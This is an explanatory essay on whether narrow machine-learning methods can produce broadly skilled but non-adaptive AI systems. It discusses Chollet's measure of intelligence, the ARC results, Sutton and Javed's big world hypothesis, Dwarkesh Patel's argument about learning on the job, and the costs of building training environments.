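# Can narrow machine learning methods produce broadly capable systems that cannot adapt?

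## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence research has had two goals since it began. AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* (2021), part of a long-running Stanford study of the field, describes them as narrow AI, which excels at specific tasks, and general AI, which has the flexibility of human intelligence. According to the study, every leading application at that time was narrow. The distinction has since become less clear, because a single general-purpose model can now summarise text, write code and generate images. This revives the old question of whether engineers could achieve general AI just by doing enough narrow work.

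Suppose a company gathers road footage, uses it to train a driving system, and spends years testing the result. It then builds a bookkeeping system with a separate team and separate data, and after that a system that runs an X-ray machine and checks the images. It combines the three in one product. The owner of a plant nursery buys the product and asks it to run her greenhouse, a job for which the company has never gathered data.

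On that first day, the product might do nothing useful. It might handle whatever resembles its old jobs, such as the seed invoices, but let the tomatoes die. It might try things, keep track of what worked and be competent by the end of the month. Or the company might hear of the complaint, spend a year collecting greenhouse data and send out an update, after which the product runs greenhouses very well. In this last case the engineers did the learning, although to the nursery owner it may look as if the product learned slowly. The engineers will have to do more work when the next unforeseen job comes up.

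Adaptation means becoming competent at a task that neither the system nor its developers prepared for. Broad competence means skill at many different tasks, whether or not the system can learn new ones. The joined product certainly has broad competence, but whether it is generally intelligent depends on how large a part of intelligence one thinks adaptation is.

The design has precedents. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, describes a "big-switch approach", in which a robot recognises whether it is facing a chess board or a bridge table and starts the matching program. He thought this might work for a few tasks. McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, reports that a few people expected human-level intelligence to come from writing large numbers of programs of the existing kind and assembling vast stores of facts, while most researchers thought the field needed new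 fundamental ideas. He was writing before today's large trained models existed, so the opinions he reports are weak evidence of what such models can do.

### How a model gets its skills

Most modern systems rest on a neural network, a program made of many small processing units in layers. Engineers call the units neurons, by loose analogy with the brain, and each connection between them has a strength called its weight. The weights are set through training rather than by hand. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, developers feed the network examples, and when it makes mistakes an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Suppose a bookkeeping network files an invoice for a printer under stationery, when the right answer is equipment. The algorithm works out which weights pushed the answer towards stationery, shifts them slightly the other way, and goes on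 to the next invoice. After enough of these corrections, the network can usually file invoices that were not among its examples.

The corrections need a standard for what counts as right. In supervised learning, people provide it by labeling the examples. In self-supervised learning, it comes from the data. AI100 gives the example of a network that has to predict the next word in a sentence that begins "I really enjoyed reading your". In reinforcement learning, the system takes actions, often in a simulation, and receives a reward signal based on how well it did.

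Then the company ships the product, normally with frozen weights, which means the model's internal numbers stay the same however much anyone uses it. If a customer corrects the bookkeeper on Monday, that affects its work on Tuesday only if something puts the correction back into the model's input. Developers do improve models after release, but they have to do it themselves, by training the models further or connecting them to databases of recent facts.

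A narrow method builds skill at one specified task from data, rules or simulation gathered for that task. Skill here means measured performance at the task, however the system acquired it. For the driver, the company might send out cars with cameras and have workers label the pedestrians, cones and traffic lights in the footage. Engineers might build a simulator for events too rare or dangerous to wait for, such as a child running out between parked cars. They might also write some of the structure by hand, perhaps a detailed map, a rule for red lights, and a division between the part that recognises objects and the part that plans a path. Then they might test the car, find that it brakes for plastic bags, collect more footage of them, retrain it and test again.

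This patching can go on for years, because driving has a long tail of situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter. The method has nonetheless put driverless taxis on city streets. O'Reilly's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* points out that a self-driving car recognises patterns, reasons and plans, which is nearly the whole of AI, yet lacks the flexibility to hold a conversation or lay out a garden. Engineers could probably rework many of its parts for other jobs, but the car could not do this itself.

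A system with hand-written structure can perform well without any learning. MYCIN, a medical program from 1974, diagnosed bacterial blood infections using rules its builders derived from interviews with experts. According to McCarthy, it did better than medical students or practising doctors, provided its users respected its limits. It had concepts of bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but not of patients, hospitals, death or events in time. The experts knew about all of these, but the builders had to fit what the experts told them into the program's framework.

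### Narrow tasks, narrow methods and non-adaptive systems

People use "narrow" to describe tasks, methods and finished systems, and it is easy to mistake a claim about one for a claim about another. A narrow task is a single specified job, such as playing Go. A non-adaptive system gains a new task only when its developers rebuild or retrain it. A narrow method often accompanies a narrow task and a non-adaptive system, but it doesn't have to.

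Researchers mastered Go, a narrow task, without using a narrow method. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in four games out of five. The programs DeepMind developed from it relied far less on human games, on features specific to Go, and even on being given the rules in advance. AI100 concludes that a general method produced a Go player that was not itself general.

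Narrow methods can also help produce a system that covers many tasks. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) describe Gato, a network that uses the same weights to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. For the simulated control tasks, the team recorded the play of specialist programs trained by reinforcement learning. It then trained Gato to reproduce the recorded actions, and also trained it on text and images. On a scale where random play scores 0% and the specialist scores 100%, Gato passed 50% on more than 450 of 604 tasks.

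Reed and colleagues hoped that an agent this broad would need little extra data to succeed at still more tasks, but Gato did poorly at this. *REGENT* (2024), a paper on a later agent, reports that Gato struggled to transfer to an unseen Atari game even after fine-tuning (further training on the new task), whatever data it had started from. Gato's successor, RoboCat, took on new manipulation tasks through repeated cycles of fine-tuning, data collection and training from scratch, which is close to a textbook case of a non-adaptive system. One suggested reason for Gato's trouble is that its input window held only 1,024 tokens (small chunks of data), too few for a useful set of examples. Gato is therefore good evidence that a system can be broadly competent while adapting very little, but weak evidence that broadly competent systems must be so limited.

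Newer robots are harder to classify as adaptive or non-adaptive. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), training on up to 64 loosely related tasks produced no generalization to unseen ones. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) also finds that today's generalist robots are unreliable in a new environment without preparation, but that a single successful demonstration, followed by practice, is often enough for them to improve. Somebody still has to supply the demonstration and set up the practice, but that is much less work than a year of data collection. This suggests that whether a system counts as "non-adaptive" depends partly on how much help it needs.

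A system can still adapt when its weights are frozen. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) tests a model that predicts what will happen next in a small grid world. The model was trained on the world's mechanisms one at a time, then tested on pairs that were not in its training. With its weights frozen, it predicted correctly 31.6% of the time with no examples and 69.3% of the time with 256 observed moves in its input. This is in-context learning, which means doing a new task from examples or feedback in the input. However, the domain is tiny and the new pairs consist of familiar parts. When the researchers introduced a gate that should block sideways movement, the model often predicted motion straight through it.

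### How new is new?

The answer depends on what counts as an unfamiliar task, and tasks can be unfamiliar to different degrees. Chollet (2019) offers a scale in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defines generalization as the ability to handle situations or tasks that differ from those encountered before. A program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible position has no generalization in this sense, since nothing in the game can be new to it.

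Local generalization is the ability to handle new cases of a known task, given plenty of examples. Chollet's example is a classifier that sorts new pictures of cats and dogs after training on many labelled ones. Broad generalization is the ability to handle a whole domain without further human help, including situations the system's creators could not have foreseen. A car that could drive itself anywhere would have it, as would a robot that could make coffee in a random kitchen. Extreme generalization is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 Chollet knew of no example of extreme generalization outside biology, and he doubted that even the most advanced AI systems had achieved broad generalization.

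Systems can easily fail to achieve even local generalization. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) compares control programs for racing drones. One had trained on a single track whose first turn went right. On a new track, it wrongly turned right again and crashed. Adding one gate along its usual path also made it crash. A program with more varied training raced at high speed on a broad range of tracks it had never flown. That is a large practical gain, but probably still local generalization, because Chollet classed tests on unseen levels of a known video game as local, and an unseen track is much the same. The company's driver needs broad generalization if it is to go anywhere, and the greenhouse requires something closer to extreme generalization.

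Generalization also depends on whose experience sets the baseline. Chollet separates system-centric generalization, where the situation is new to the system, from developer-aware generalization, where it is new to the developers as well. Suppose an engineer looks through a thousand pictures of cats and dogs and writes fixed rules for telling them apart, perhaps about ears and muzzles. The program has had no training, so by the system-centric standard every picture is new to it, including those thousand, and a good score on them would look like remarkable generalization from no experience. But the engineer had studied those pictures and put what she noticed into the rules. The developer-aware test therefore uses only pictures she hasn't seen. Chollet notes that this amounts to treating the developer as part of the system.

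The distinction explains why the greenhouse update proves little about the joined product. Once the engineers have collected greenhouse data, the product may do well immediately in a greenhouse it has never encountered, which is real but local generalization. But the developers already know the task of running a greenhouse, so success at it is no evidence of adaptation. Hernández-Orallo makes a similar point about Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, saying that one could say the research team defeated him with the help of a powerful computer.

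The standard is harder to apply to a model trained on data from across the internet. No developer has read all of that data, so nobody can say with confidence which tasks appeared in training.

### Two definitions of AI

The disagreement about the greenhouse comes from a disagreement about what the field is for. In 1968 Marvin Minsky, one of its founders, defined AI as the effort to get machines to do whatever "would require intelligence if done by men", as *A brief history of AI* (2021) quotes him. By that definition the joined product is a great success, because driving, bookkeeping and radiography all take intelligence in people, and the definition doesn't cover how the machine came to do them.

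Chollet contrasts this with a definition he credits to McCarthy, which Hernández-Orallo paraphrased as getting machines to do tasks that are new to them and that nobody has prepared them for. By that standard, only what happens in the greenhouse before the update counts.

The attribution to McCarthy is a little loose. His own definition was "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines", and Hernández-Orallo offers the longer sentence as a step beyond it. McCarthy is also an awkward source to cite for the idea that generality comes from learning, because, as Chollet himself says, McCarthy thought the key to generality was better knowledge bases. Hernández-Orallo considers both specialised and general systems legitimate, and wants researchers to judge specialised systems by their tasks and general ones by their abilities.

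### Where the answers divide

Four views of the joined product recur in the debate. Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, holds that developers can produce as much skill as they like with data and built-in knowledge, so the product could be excellent at all its jobs and show no intelligence. Others hold that new tasks will keep arising that nobody listed, so no fixed set of skills, however large, will be enough. A more optimistic camp expects a system to become able to adapt once it has trained on enough different things. And some think the question focuses too much on the single system, because specialist systems, together with the developers who build new ones, can do the work that people want from general intelligence.

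People who hold these views disagree about facts and about what "intelligent" means. Some see the record of driverless cars as proof of what patient engineering can do, and others see it as a measure of how much that engineering costs. They disagree about how well current models handle truly unfamiliar tasks, and about whether lasting learning requires the weights to change during use. They also disagree about whether a system would count as intelligent if it could do nearly every existing job but could not learn a new one.

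## The view that skill can be bought without intelligence

Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, argues that a high score on a task is weak evidence about a system until we know how much help the system had beforehand. He doesn't deny that the combined product would be useful.

### Two ways to buy skill

Developers can raise a system's score on a known task without making the system better at learning, either by writing their own knowledge of the task into the program or by giving it more training examples. Chollet calls both methods "buying" skill, and he thinks that with an unlimited supply of either, developers can reach any level of skill they like.

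The engineer who wrote fixed rules for telling cats from dogs used her knowledge to give the program its skill. Chollet considers such a program no more intelligent than the ink and paper that hold the proof of a theorem. In the 1960s a researcher did much the same as the engineer with ANALOGY, a program that could solve a kind of geometric puzzle used in intelligence tests.

Data can also produce skill without intelligence. For example, a program could play a video game using a huge table that pairs situations in the game with good moves. In a new situation, it would find the most similar entry and copy its move. The program would have very little ability to generalize, and adding entries wouldn't improve that ability. But the developers can run the game as often as they like, so they could keep adding entries until there was always a close match, and the program would then play superbly.

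Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 were much like this table. One of his examples was OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years of simulated play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found strategies within days that reliably beat it.

Skill misleads us about machines because it is good evidence of intelligence in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it within a lifetime, and could probably have learned something else instead. In the 1970s the computer scientist Allen Newell expected a chess machine to need the abilities that human players use, such as planning, perception and several kinds of learning. Deep Blue worked without most of them, and researchers found that building it taught them very little about human thought.

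The writer Pamela McCorduck observed that after successes like this, critics always said "that's not thinking." Chollet thinks the complaint that critics move the goalposts confuses a process with its product. The intelligence involved in computer chess belonged to the researchers, who used it to make the program.

In Chollet's view, a longer list of tasks doesn't help if the developers know the list. They can prepare for each task separately, so a test with fifty known tasks measures fifty separately acquired skills. In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* (2024), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what good intelligence is if a model can train on practically everything. Chollet granted that memorization can automate almost anything "as long as it's a static distribution", meaning that the situations a system will face stay like the ones in its training.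 This is a large concession, because it implies that a company could automate most existing jobs by narrow methods, as long as the jobs don't change much.

### Narrow success as a first step

Long before Chollet, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked a related idea, which he called the first-step fallacy. This is the belief that AI has been advancing continuously towards general intelligence, so that any improvement in a program, however small, counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell took up the argument in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She pointed out that people had greeted Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and the language model GPT-3 as first steps towards general intelligence. Like Dreyfus, she saw common sense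 as the recurring obstacle to such progress.

The monkey comparison doesn't explain why progress with narrow methods should stop. Chollet offers a reason in *Deep Learning with Python*, which he calls the shortcut rule. People who work towards a single measure of success usually achieve it, but sacrifice everything they weren't measuring. In 2009 Netflix ran a contest with a $1 million prize for the most accurate film recommendations, then never used the winning system because it was too complicated and costly to run. Similarly, researchers built a machine that could only play chess because that was easier than building a mind.

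He concludes that "there is no path from a collection of task-specific skills to general intelligence". I think the shortcut rule supports something weaker.

This view explains why success at a narrow task is poor evidence of progress towards general intelligence. But tools and methods from narrow work can still prove useful for broader work, as the methods behind AlphaGo did.

### The measure, term by term

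In the 2019 paper, Chollet expresses his view as a formula. He first distinguishes the intelligent system, which learns, from the skill program it produces to do a task. For a neural network, the training procedure is part of the intelligent system, and the trained network is a skill program. The joined product, with its frozen weights, is therefore a bundle of skill programs.

The formula measures information by algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost always have high complexity because no program much shorter than the full list can produce them. Chollet also uses a relative version, the length of the shortest program when it can draw on other information that doesn't count toward its length.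 If you already have a program that runs a tomato greenhouse, you may need only a few more lines to make it work for cucumbers.

The *scope* is the set of tasks used to measure intelligence. Chollet thinks every measure needs one, because no mind is good at everything. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map but surprisingly bad at finding the longest one. Each task in the scope has a level of skill that counts as solving it, and a weight for how much we value solving it.

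A *curriculum* is the series of situations, responses and feedback that the system goes through in training. Some curricula teach better than others, so the formula includes every curriculum that gets the system to the required skill and weights each by its probability. A system that succeeds only some of the time therefore scores lower.

*Priors* are the share of the solution that the system contains before training on the task begins. Only information relevant to the task counts, so there is almost no penalty if a greenhouse system also contains information about French.

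*Experience* is the relevant, new information that the system receives in training, summed over each step. If a fast learner gets everything it needs from the first ten of a hundred steps, the other ninety add nothing to its total, while all hundred count for a slow learner that needs them.

*Generalization difficulty* is the share of the solution still missing when one has both the starting system and the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training. Chollet gives an example with two training points on a line, −0.75, labeled false, and 0.15, labeled true. A very short rule, that anything above zero is true, fits both points but fails on a test point at −0.1, whose correct label is true. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, so handling new cases can require keeping information that seemed useless in training.

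For each task, the formula combines these terms as follows:

contribution = value × skill × expected [generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

"Expected" here refers to the weighting by curriculum. The system's intelligence is the average contribution over all the tasks in the scope.

### A toy example

In a toy example with invented numbers, two systems learn to run the same greenhouse, and both keep the same share of the tomatoes alive. The shortest program that performs this well is 1,000 bits long.

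The first system is the joined product after its greenhouse update. The company's year of data collection gave it 900 of the 1,000 bits before it started, so its priors are 0.9. It learns the other 100 on site, such as which vent sticks, so its experience is 0.1. The shortest program that would have handled the practice period, combined with what the system started with, still lacks 50 bits, so the generalization difficulty is 0.05. The ratio is 0.05 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1), or 0.05.

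The second system has never dealt with plants. It starts with 200 useful bits, perhaps about clocks, taps and thermometers, and gets the other 800 from practice. The practice weeks happen to be sunny, so a fixed watering timetable would have been enough for them. But the system also records how humidity affects the leaves, and it uses this in a later damp spell. The timetable and the starting knowledge together leave 600 bits missing, so the ratio is 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8), or 0.6. That is twelve times the first system's ratio, although both grow the same tomatoes. If the second system needed every lesson twice, its experience would rise to 1.6 and its ratio would fall to about 0.33.

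If the developers supply all 1,000 bits in advance, the priors are 1, the system has nothing left to learn, and nothing is missing afterwards, so the ratio is 0 ÷ 1. The measure approaches zero steadily as the developers supply more. Any part of the solution that the system starts with can't be missing later, so the generalization difficulty is at most 1 minus the priors. The ratio is then at most (1 − priors) ÷ priors, which is about 0.11 when the developers supply 90% of the solution and about 0.01 when they supply 99%.

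Training data can also produce skill without intelligence. If the training covers every possible situation, the shortest program that performs perfectly in training will also pass the test, so the generalization difficulty is zero.

This is also why Chollet doesn't treat breadth as evidence of intelligence. If the company adds a hundred more jobs and fully prepares the product for each, every one of them counts as zero in the average. The nursery owner may still prefer the updated product, because it doesn't have to learn on the job and risk killing tomatoes.

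### Can anyone apply the measure?

Nobody can calculate Chollet's measure exactly, because it relies on algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, and no program can find that length for every output. Compressing a file gives an upper limit on its complexity, but the true figure may be much lower. Chollet's formula subtracts and divides such estimates, so their errors could make the result too high or too low.

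Chollet knows this, and writes of using a computable approximation. For practical comparisons, he suggests choosing tasks that both systems can learn, fixing a level of skill, making sure the systems start with similar knowledge, and measuring how much experience each needs to reach that level. This experiment is workable, but it measures only one of the terms and depends on the two systems having similar priors.

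That condition is hard to meet for a model trained on much of the internet, because nobody knows how much of the web's advice on tomatoes the model has retained in usable form. Even in 2019, Chollet wrote that prior knowledge would be "generally impractical to fully quantify".

The problem came up when Patel mentioned Google's Gemini 1.5. Google had prompted the model with a dictionary and a grammar book for a language with fewer than 200 living speakers, and the model could then translate the language. Patel took this as a sign that it could learn something new. Chollet assumed that it had found a suitable template in its vast training data. He may have been right, but he could explain almost any success this way, because nobody can search the training data for everything that might serve as a template. If he always did, no result could count against his view.

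One way around this is to make a task less familiar without making it harder. Chollet's example is the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. He told Patel that language models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common online, but failed with a shift of nine. A system that had learned the general method would handle all shifts equally well. Researchers can run this kind of test without knowing everything in the training data, although a failure in 2024 doesn't show what models can do now.

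Chollet's textbook also describes developers adding skill one question at a time. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT would answer that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same, because it had learned the answer to the familiar trick question about one kilo of each. The developers then patched the mistake. He says more than 25,000 people work full time reviewing failures like this and supplying better answers. If so, a good deal of narrow work goes into models that look general.

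### From driving to flying

In another podcast interview, *François Chollet* (2020), Lex Fridman suggested that driving was one of the most interesting tests of intelligence, but Chollet disagreed. They were discussing level 5 automation, in which a car can drive without human help anywhere a person could. A level 4 car also drives itself, but only in certain places or conditions.

Chollet thought that an approach based purely on learning could probably reach level 4 self-driving but probably not level 5, because there was too little data about rare situations. With infinite data, he said, developers could simply train one network to do all the driving, so the obstacle was "really just a scale problem". He considered this approach inefficient and preferred that engineers write an explicit model of the car's surroundings and use neural networks for perception. With either approach, he said,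 reaching level 5 would not demonstrate "intelligence of any generality at all".

He proposed instead to ask the level 5 driver to learn to fly a commercial airliner, and to see how much training data and human involvement it needs. The 2019 paper proposes a similar test for video games. After the developers have finished their system, an independent judge invents variants of a game and measures how much practice the system needs on each.

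The airliner test measures how much training a system needs, rather than giving a pass or a fail. This seems right, since people also need a lot of training to fly. The test has to be a surprise, because developers who know about it in advance can start training a system for it. The joined product would do badly on the greenhouse version, where it needed a year of data and the work of a whole team.

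All this is hard to reconcile with the 2019 paper, where Chollet lists a level 5 car as an example of broad generalization, which extends to situations a system's creators could not have foreseen. It is unclear how the same car could also show no generality at all.

The answer depends partly on whether the developers anticipated the situations. Two self-driving cars might both stop correctly for a carnival float, and a passenger couldn't tell them apart. If the first car's developers had footage of hundreds of floats, its stopping is local generalization. If nobody who worked on the second car ever thought about floats, its stopping is a small example of broad generalization. In 2019 Chollet was describing a car that can handle situations its developers didn't foresee, while in 2020 he was describing one whose developers had prepared for almost every situation.

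This works for a car with infinite data, which no real car will have. Fridman objected that driving keeps producing new situations, perhaps one a month. Chollet answered that a statistical model could still handle these rare situations with enough data. But in 2019 he had called the necessary coverage "impractical to obtain", and cited a finding that 30 million training situations were not enough. A real level 5 car would therefore have to handle some situations that its developers had not foreseen, which is broad generalization by the 2019 definition.

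The explicit model that Chollet recommends makes the case less clear-cut. Suppose engineers write a rule that the car must not hit any solid object in its path. The rule covers the float even though no engineer thought of floats, but the useful idea still came from the engineers. Under the formula, the car generalizes broadly but gets a low score because so much of the solution was in its priors. The remark about "no generality at all" is therefore too strong if taken literally, but the two statements are compatible if it means that driving well is no evidence of an ability to learn other things.

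### How Chollet's forecast changed

In 2024 Chollet told Patel that he was "pretty skeptical" that a large language model would score 80% within a year on ARC, the set of unfamiliar puzzles he had published with his measure. He said he would change his mind if he saw a "critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted on the fly to something truly new. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, or 88% with far more computing power.

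He partly changed his mind. In the textbook he writes that o3 showed "signs of genuine fluid intelligence", meaning the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, but he objects that the higher score cost over $20,000 per puzzle. His definition had included efficiency since 2019, but the 2019 formula counts information, not computing cost, which he mentions only as a possible addition. His objection therefore relies on a different kind of efficiency.

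By then Chollet thought the field had moved beyond just making models bigger. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he saw a shift in 2024 towards systems that adapt while they work on a problem, and thought this explained the progress on ARC. He still expected that deep learning would need to be combined with a search through possible programs.

A second expectation failed in 2026. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded, had released a set of small games without instructions and expected AI systems to keep needing more moves than people to work them out. The number of moves is a rough count of experience, the term in Chollet's formula that is easiest to measure. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that in September, OpenAI's new model used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of the levels. The foundation called this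 a "step-function change" in what leading models can do. It did not call the model generally intelligent, because the games have fixed rules and goals and are much simpler than the real world. Chollet reviewed the post before publication.

Two days later, Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reported that he now thought progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and that he had brought forward his forecast for artificial general intelligence. This is a Portuguese magazine's account of his opinion, so it is better evidence of the direction of the change than of his exact words. In October 2026, Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* reprinted his 2024 remark that OpenAI had set back progress towards general intelligence "by five to 10 years", which predates both o3 and Astra.

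## The view that no fixed stock of skills is enough

Chollet granted to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that memorization could automate almost any job whose situations stay the same. Patel has since argued that hardly any job meets this condition, because work changes from day to day and much of what a worker knows is useful in only one workplace. If he is right, the joined product would have trouble well before it reached the greenhouse. Its bookkeeper would work poorly in most offices, because each has its own suppliers and its own way of recording a refund.

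Patel came to this view partly through his own work. In a June essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), he wrote that he had spent over a hundred hours trying to build language model tools to tidy his show's transcripts and pick out clips to post. He rated them five out of ten, which he thought impressive, but they didn't improve with practice as a person would.

### Patel's dilemma

Six months later, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he turned this complaint into an argument about the whole industry. He began with the training environments that AI companies were paying for, which taught models to navigate a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. A training environment is a simulated task with automatic scoring, in which developers train a model by reinforcement learning.

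Patel thinks it is odd to be excited about this kind of training and also expect human-level AI within a few years. If models will soon learn on the job, under their own direction, he argues, there is no point in teaching them Excel beforehand, just as nobody makes a new employee rehearse every program she might one day open. If they won't, then human-level AI is not close, because learning on the job is a large part of what makes people useful.

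His argument that learning on the job matters rests on a dinner conversation. A biologist said that her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and "we could easily train for that."

The researcher was probably right about the dots. Someone could label a few thousand of them and train a classifier that would handle new slides from the same laboratory. But the classifier would depend on how that laboratory prepares its slides, and the biologist has other small tasks that are just as specific to her laboratory. Patel argues that nobody will build a training pipeline for each of them. The biologist needs an assistant that she can correct in words and that will apply the correction to later slides. He says people do a hundred things a day that call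 for this sort of judgment, and concludes that no predefined set of skills can automate even one job.

He sees the same problem in robotics. People learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little training, so the hardware can already do useful work. But companies have to visit a thousand homes to collect examples of picking up dishes and folding laundry, because they have no system that learns the way a person does. Beren Millidge, whose blog post Patel quotes, compares the present effort to building expert systems such as MYCIN, except that experts now write out examples of their reasoning for a model to imitate.

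The weak point is Patel's inference that companies buy this training because they expect models to go on generalizing poorly. A reader who commented on Dwarkesh Podcast suggested that OpenAI hired Wall Street staff to produce data because it wanted a specialised product to sell to rich customers soon, which seems at least as likely. A company could expect models to learn on the job in three years and still want the revenue from Excel skills this year. Training those skills now is pointless only if models that can learn on the job arrive before the training has paid for itself.

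### The big world hypothesis

Patel's claim is about jobs. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed make a similar claim about the world in general, called the big world hypothesis. Javed presented it in a 2023 talk at the University of Alberta. According to the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii, 2023), the hypothesis is that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, the system that acts and learns. The agent therefore cannot represent the best policy, which specifies what to do in each situation, or the best value function, which estimates how well things are going.

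Noughts and crosses is a small world in this sense, because a program can store the right move for every position. By contrast, suppose that running a greenhouse perfectly all year takes 10,000 rules of thumb, and the controller has room for 100. A fixed set of 100 has to compromise between January and July. A controller that keeps replacing its rules can hold the 100 that matter this week, and so do better every week with the same memory. But it has nowhere to store the other 9,900, so it has to relearn them from what it observes. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, describe this as taking in, keeping and ejecting the right information.

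In 2026 Sutton and Javed, who had recently founded the company Oak Lab, extended the claim to simulators. According to the summary of Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator, so approximations need continuous updating. This matters for training environments because they are simulations. In a report on the pair's podcast interview, The Next Web (2026) quotes Sutton as saying that any simulation of the world is "microscopic" by comparison, and that nobody can make synthetic data for other people's minds. He also objects that somebody has to choose what to simulate. That choice brings back the dependence on human knowledge that he warned against in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*.

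Sutton had already applied the idea to employment in his interview with Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025). He said that people become useful at work because they meet their own particular part of the world, which "can't all have been put in in advance." A new employee has to learn what their own colleagues like, rather than what people like on average.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) argues that no computer is large enough to get around this, however much memory it has. The paper models the agent as a program running inside a universal computer, where the agent is part of the world it acts on. It proves that such an agent, whatever its capacity, is equivalent to one that sees only part of a world with infinitely many states.

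The proof doesn't show how much the limit matters for a given job. A pocket calculator is a fixed and extremely crude approximation to the world, and it still adds up correctly after thirty years. Javed's wording, "for many problems", allows for such cases. The hypothesis can't be used to work out how quickly a fixed approximation to bookkeeping or radiography goes out of date, and experiments haven't yet measured it. Kumar and colleagues complain that the artificial worlds used to test continual learning (gaining lasting skill during use without losing earlier skill) change in unnatural ways and don't properly capture a small agent in a big world. The research is at an early stage. In their call for the *RL in Big Worlds* workshop, which Sutton and Javed helped to organise, Levandowski, D'Eramo and colleagues (2026) describe learning during use as something they hope to enable one day.

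### When preparation pays

A cost comparison illustrates Patel's argument. Suppose a company can build a skill in advance for $1 million and then copy it to any number of customers for free, while a system able to learn on the job would need $500 worth of time and mistakes to pick up the same skill in each new workplace. Building in advance is then cheaper only if more than 2,000 workplaces need the skill.

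| Skill (invented figures) | Workplaces that need it | Cost of building in advance | Cost of learning in each workplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a popular spreadsheet | 100,000 | $1 million | $50 million |
| Using one trade's ordering system | 2,000 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Reading one laboratory's slides | 1 | $1 million | $500 |

The laboratory's slides would be a trivial loss if they were an unusual case. But suppose there are ten skills as common as the spreadsheet and a million as rare as the slides, and each group has a million uses in total. Building all the common skills costs $10 million, which is a bargain. Building all the rare ones costs $1 trillion, while learning them on the job costs $500 million. A company that can only build skills in advance will therefore do only the common half of the work, and if no system can learn on the job, people will go on doing the rest.

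Software changes make things worse for the company. If 1,000 new workplaces a year need a skill that stays useful for three years, the company can spread the $1 million cost of building it over 3,000 uses, which makes it worth building. If the software changes so much each year that the company has to start again, it can spread each $1 million over only 1,000 uses, which is too few to make the skill worth building.

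All these results depend on the ratio between the two costs. At $20,000 to build, the threshold drops from 2,000 workplaces to 40.

### How companies make training environments

The $20,000 figure is roughly what a copy of a website costs, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Dylan Patel, 2026). Vendors hire developers to imitate the pages of a site such as DoorDash, and AI companies train models to click through the imitation. OpenAI had bought hundreds of these copies by January 2026 at about that price, and it can reuse them for later models. The price doesn't include the computing needed for training.

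More than 35 companies were selling environments by then, most of them start-ups with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Some had moved on to imitations of Slack, Gmail and Salesforce, which a buyer can combine into a longer task. For example, a model might be halfway through writing a program when a simulated colleague messages it to ask for a change. Anthropic was buying from over a dozen vendors, while OpenAI used fewer but spent more on data overall.

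Programming environments were the most in demand, and companies can produce them largely by machine. Kourabi and Patel describe the public project SWE-rebench, which they expect resembles what the leading companies do. It starts from 450,000 changes that programmers proposed to open-source software and keeps those that the software's teams accepted, that describe the problem properly, and that come with tests. A language model then reads each program's files and writes instructions for installing it. The pipeline runs the tests before and after the human fix, and keeps a task only if at least one test goes from failing to passing and nothing that worked before breaks. This leaves 21,336 tasks, a little under 5% of the original number. Another project, SWE-smith, produces more tasks by having models plant new bugs in working programs.

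Other kinds of work need more people. Doctors, lawyers and financiers invent tasks, write model answers and set out how to score them. They usually work on contracts of at least three months. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Surge, one of the firms that supply such experts, had yearly revenue of close to $1 billion.

Training also takes many attempts. As Dwarkesh Patel pointed out in an earlier essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, a model that receives only a score at the end of a task gets a small, fixed amount of information, even if the attempt ran to tens of thousands of tokens. A pass or fail carries at most one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. If the model passes only one time in a hundred, each attempt carries about 0.08 bits on average. The biologist can convey much more in one sentence about what dust looks like under her microscope. Needing many attempts hardly matters for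 a programming task, which a model can try 64 times for almost nothing, but a single biological experiment can take hours and cost hundreds or thousands of dollars.

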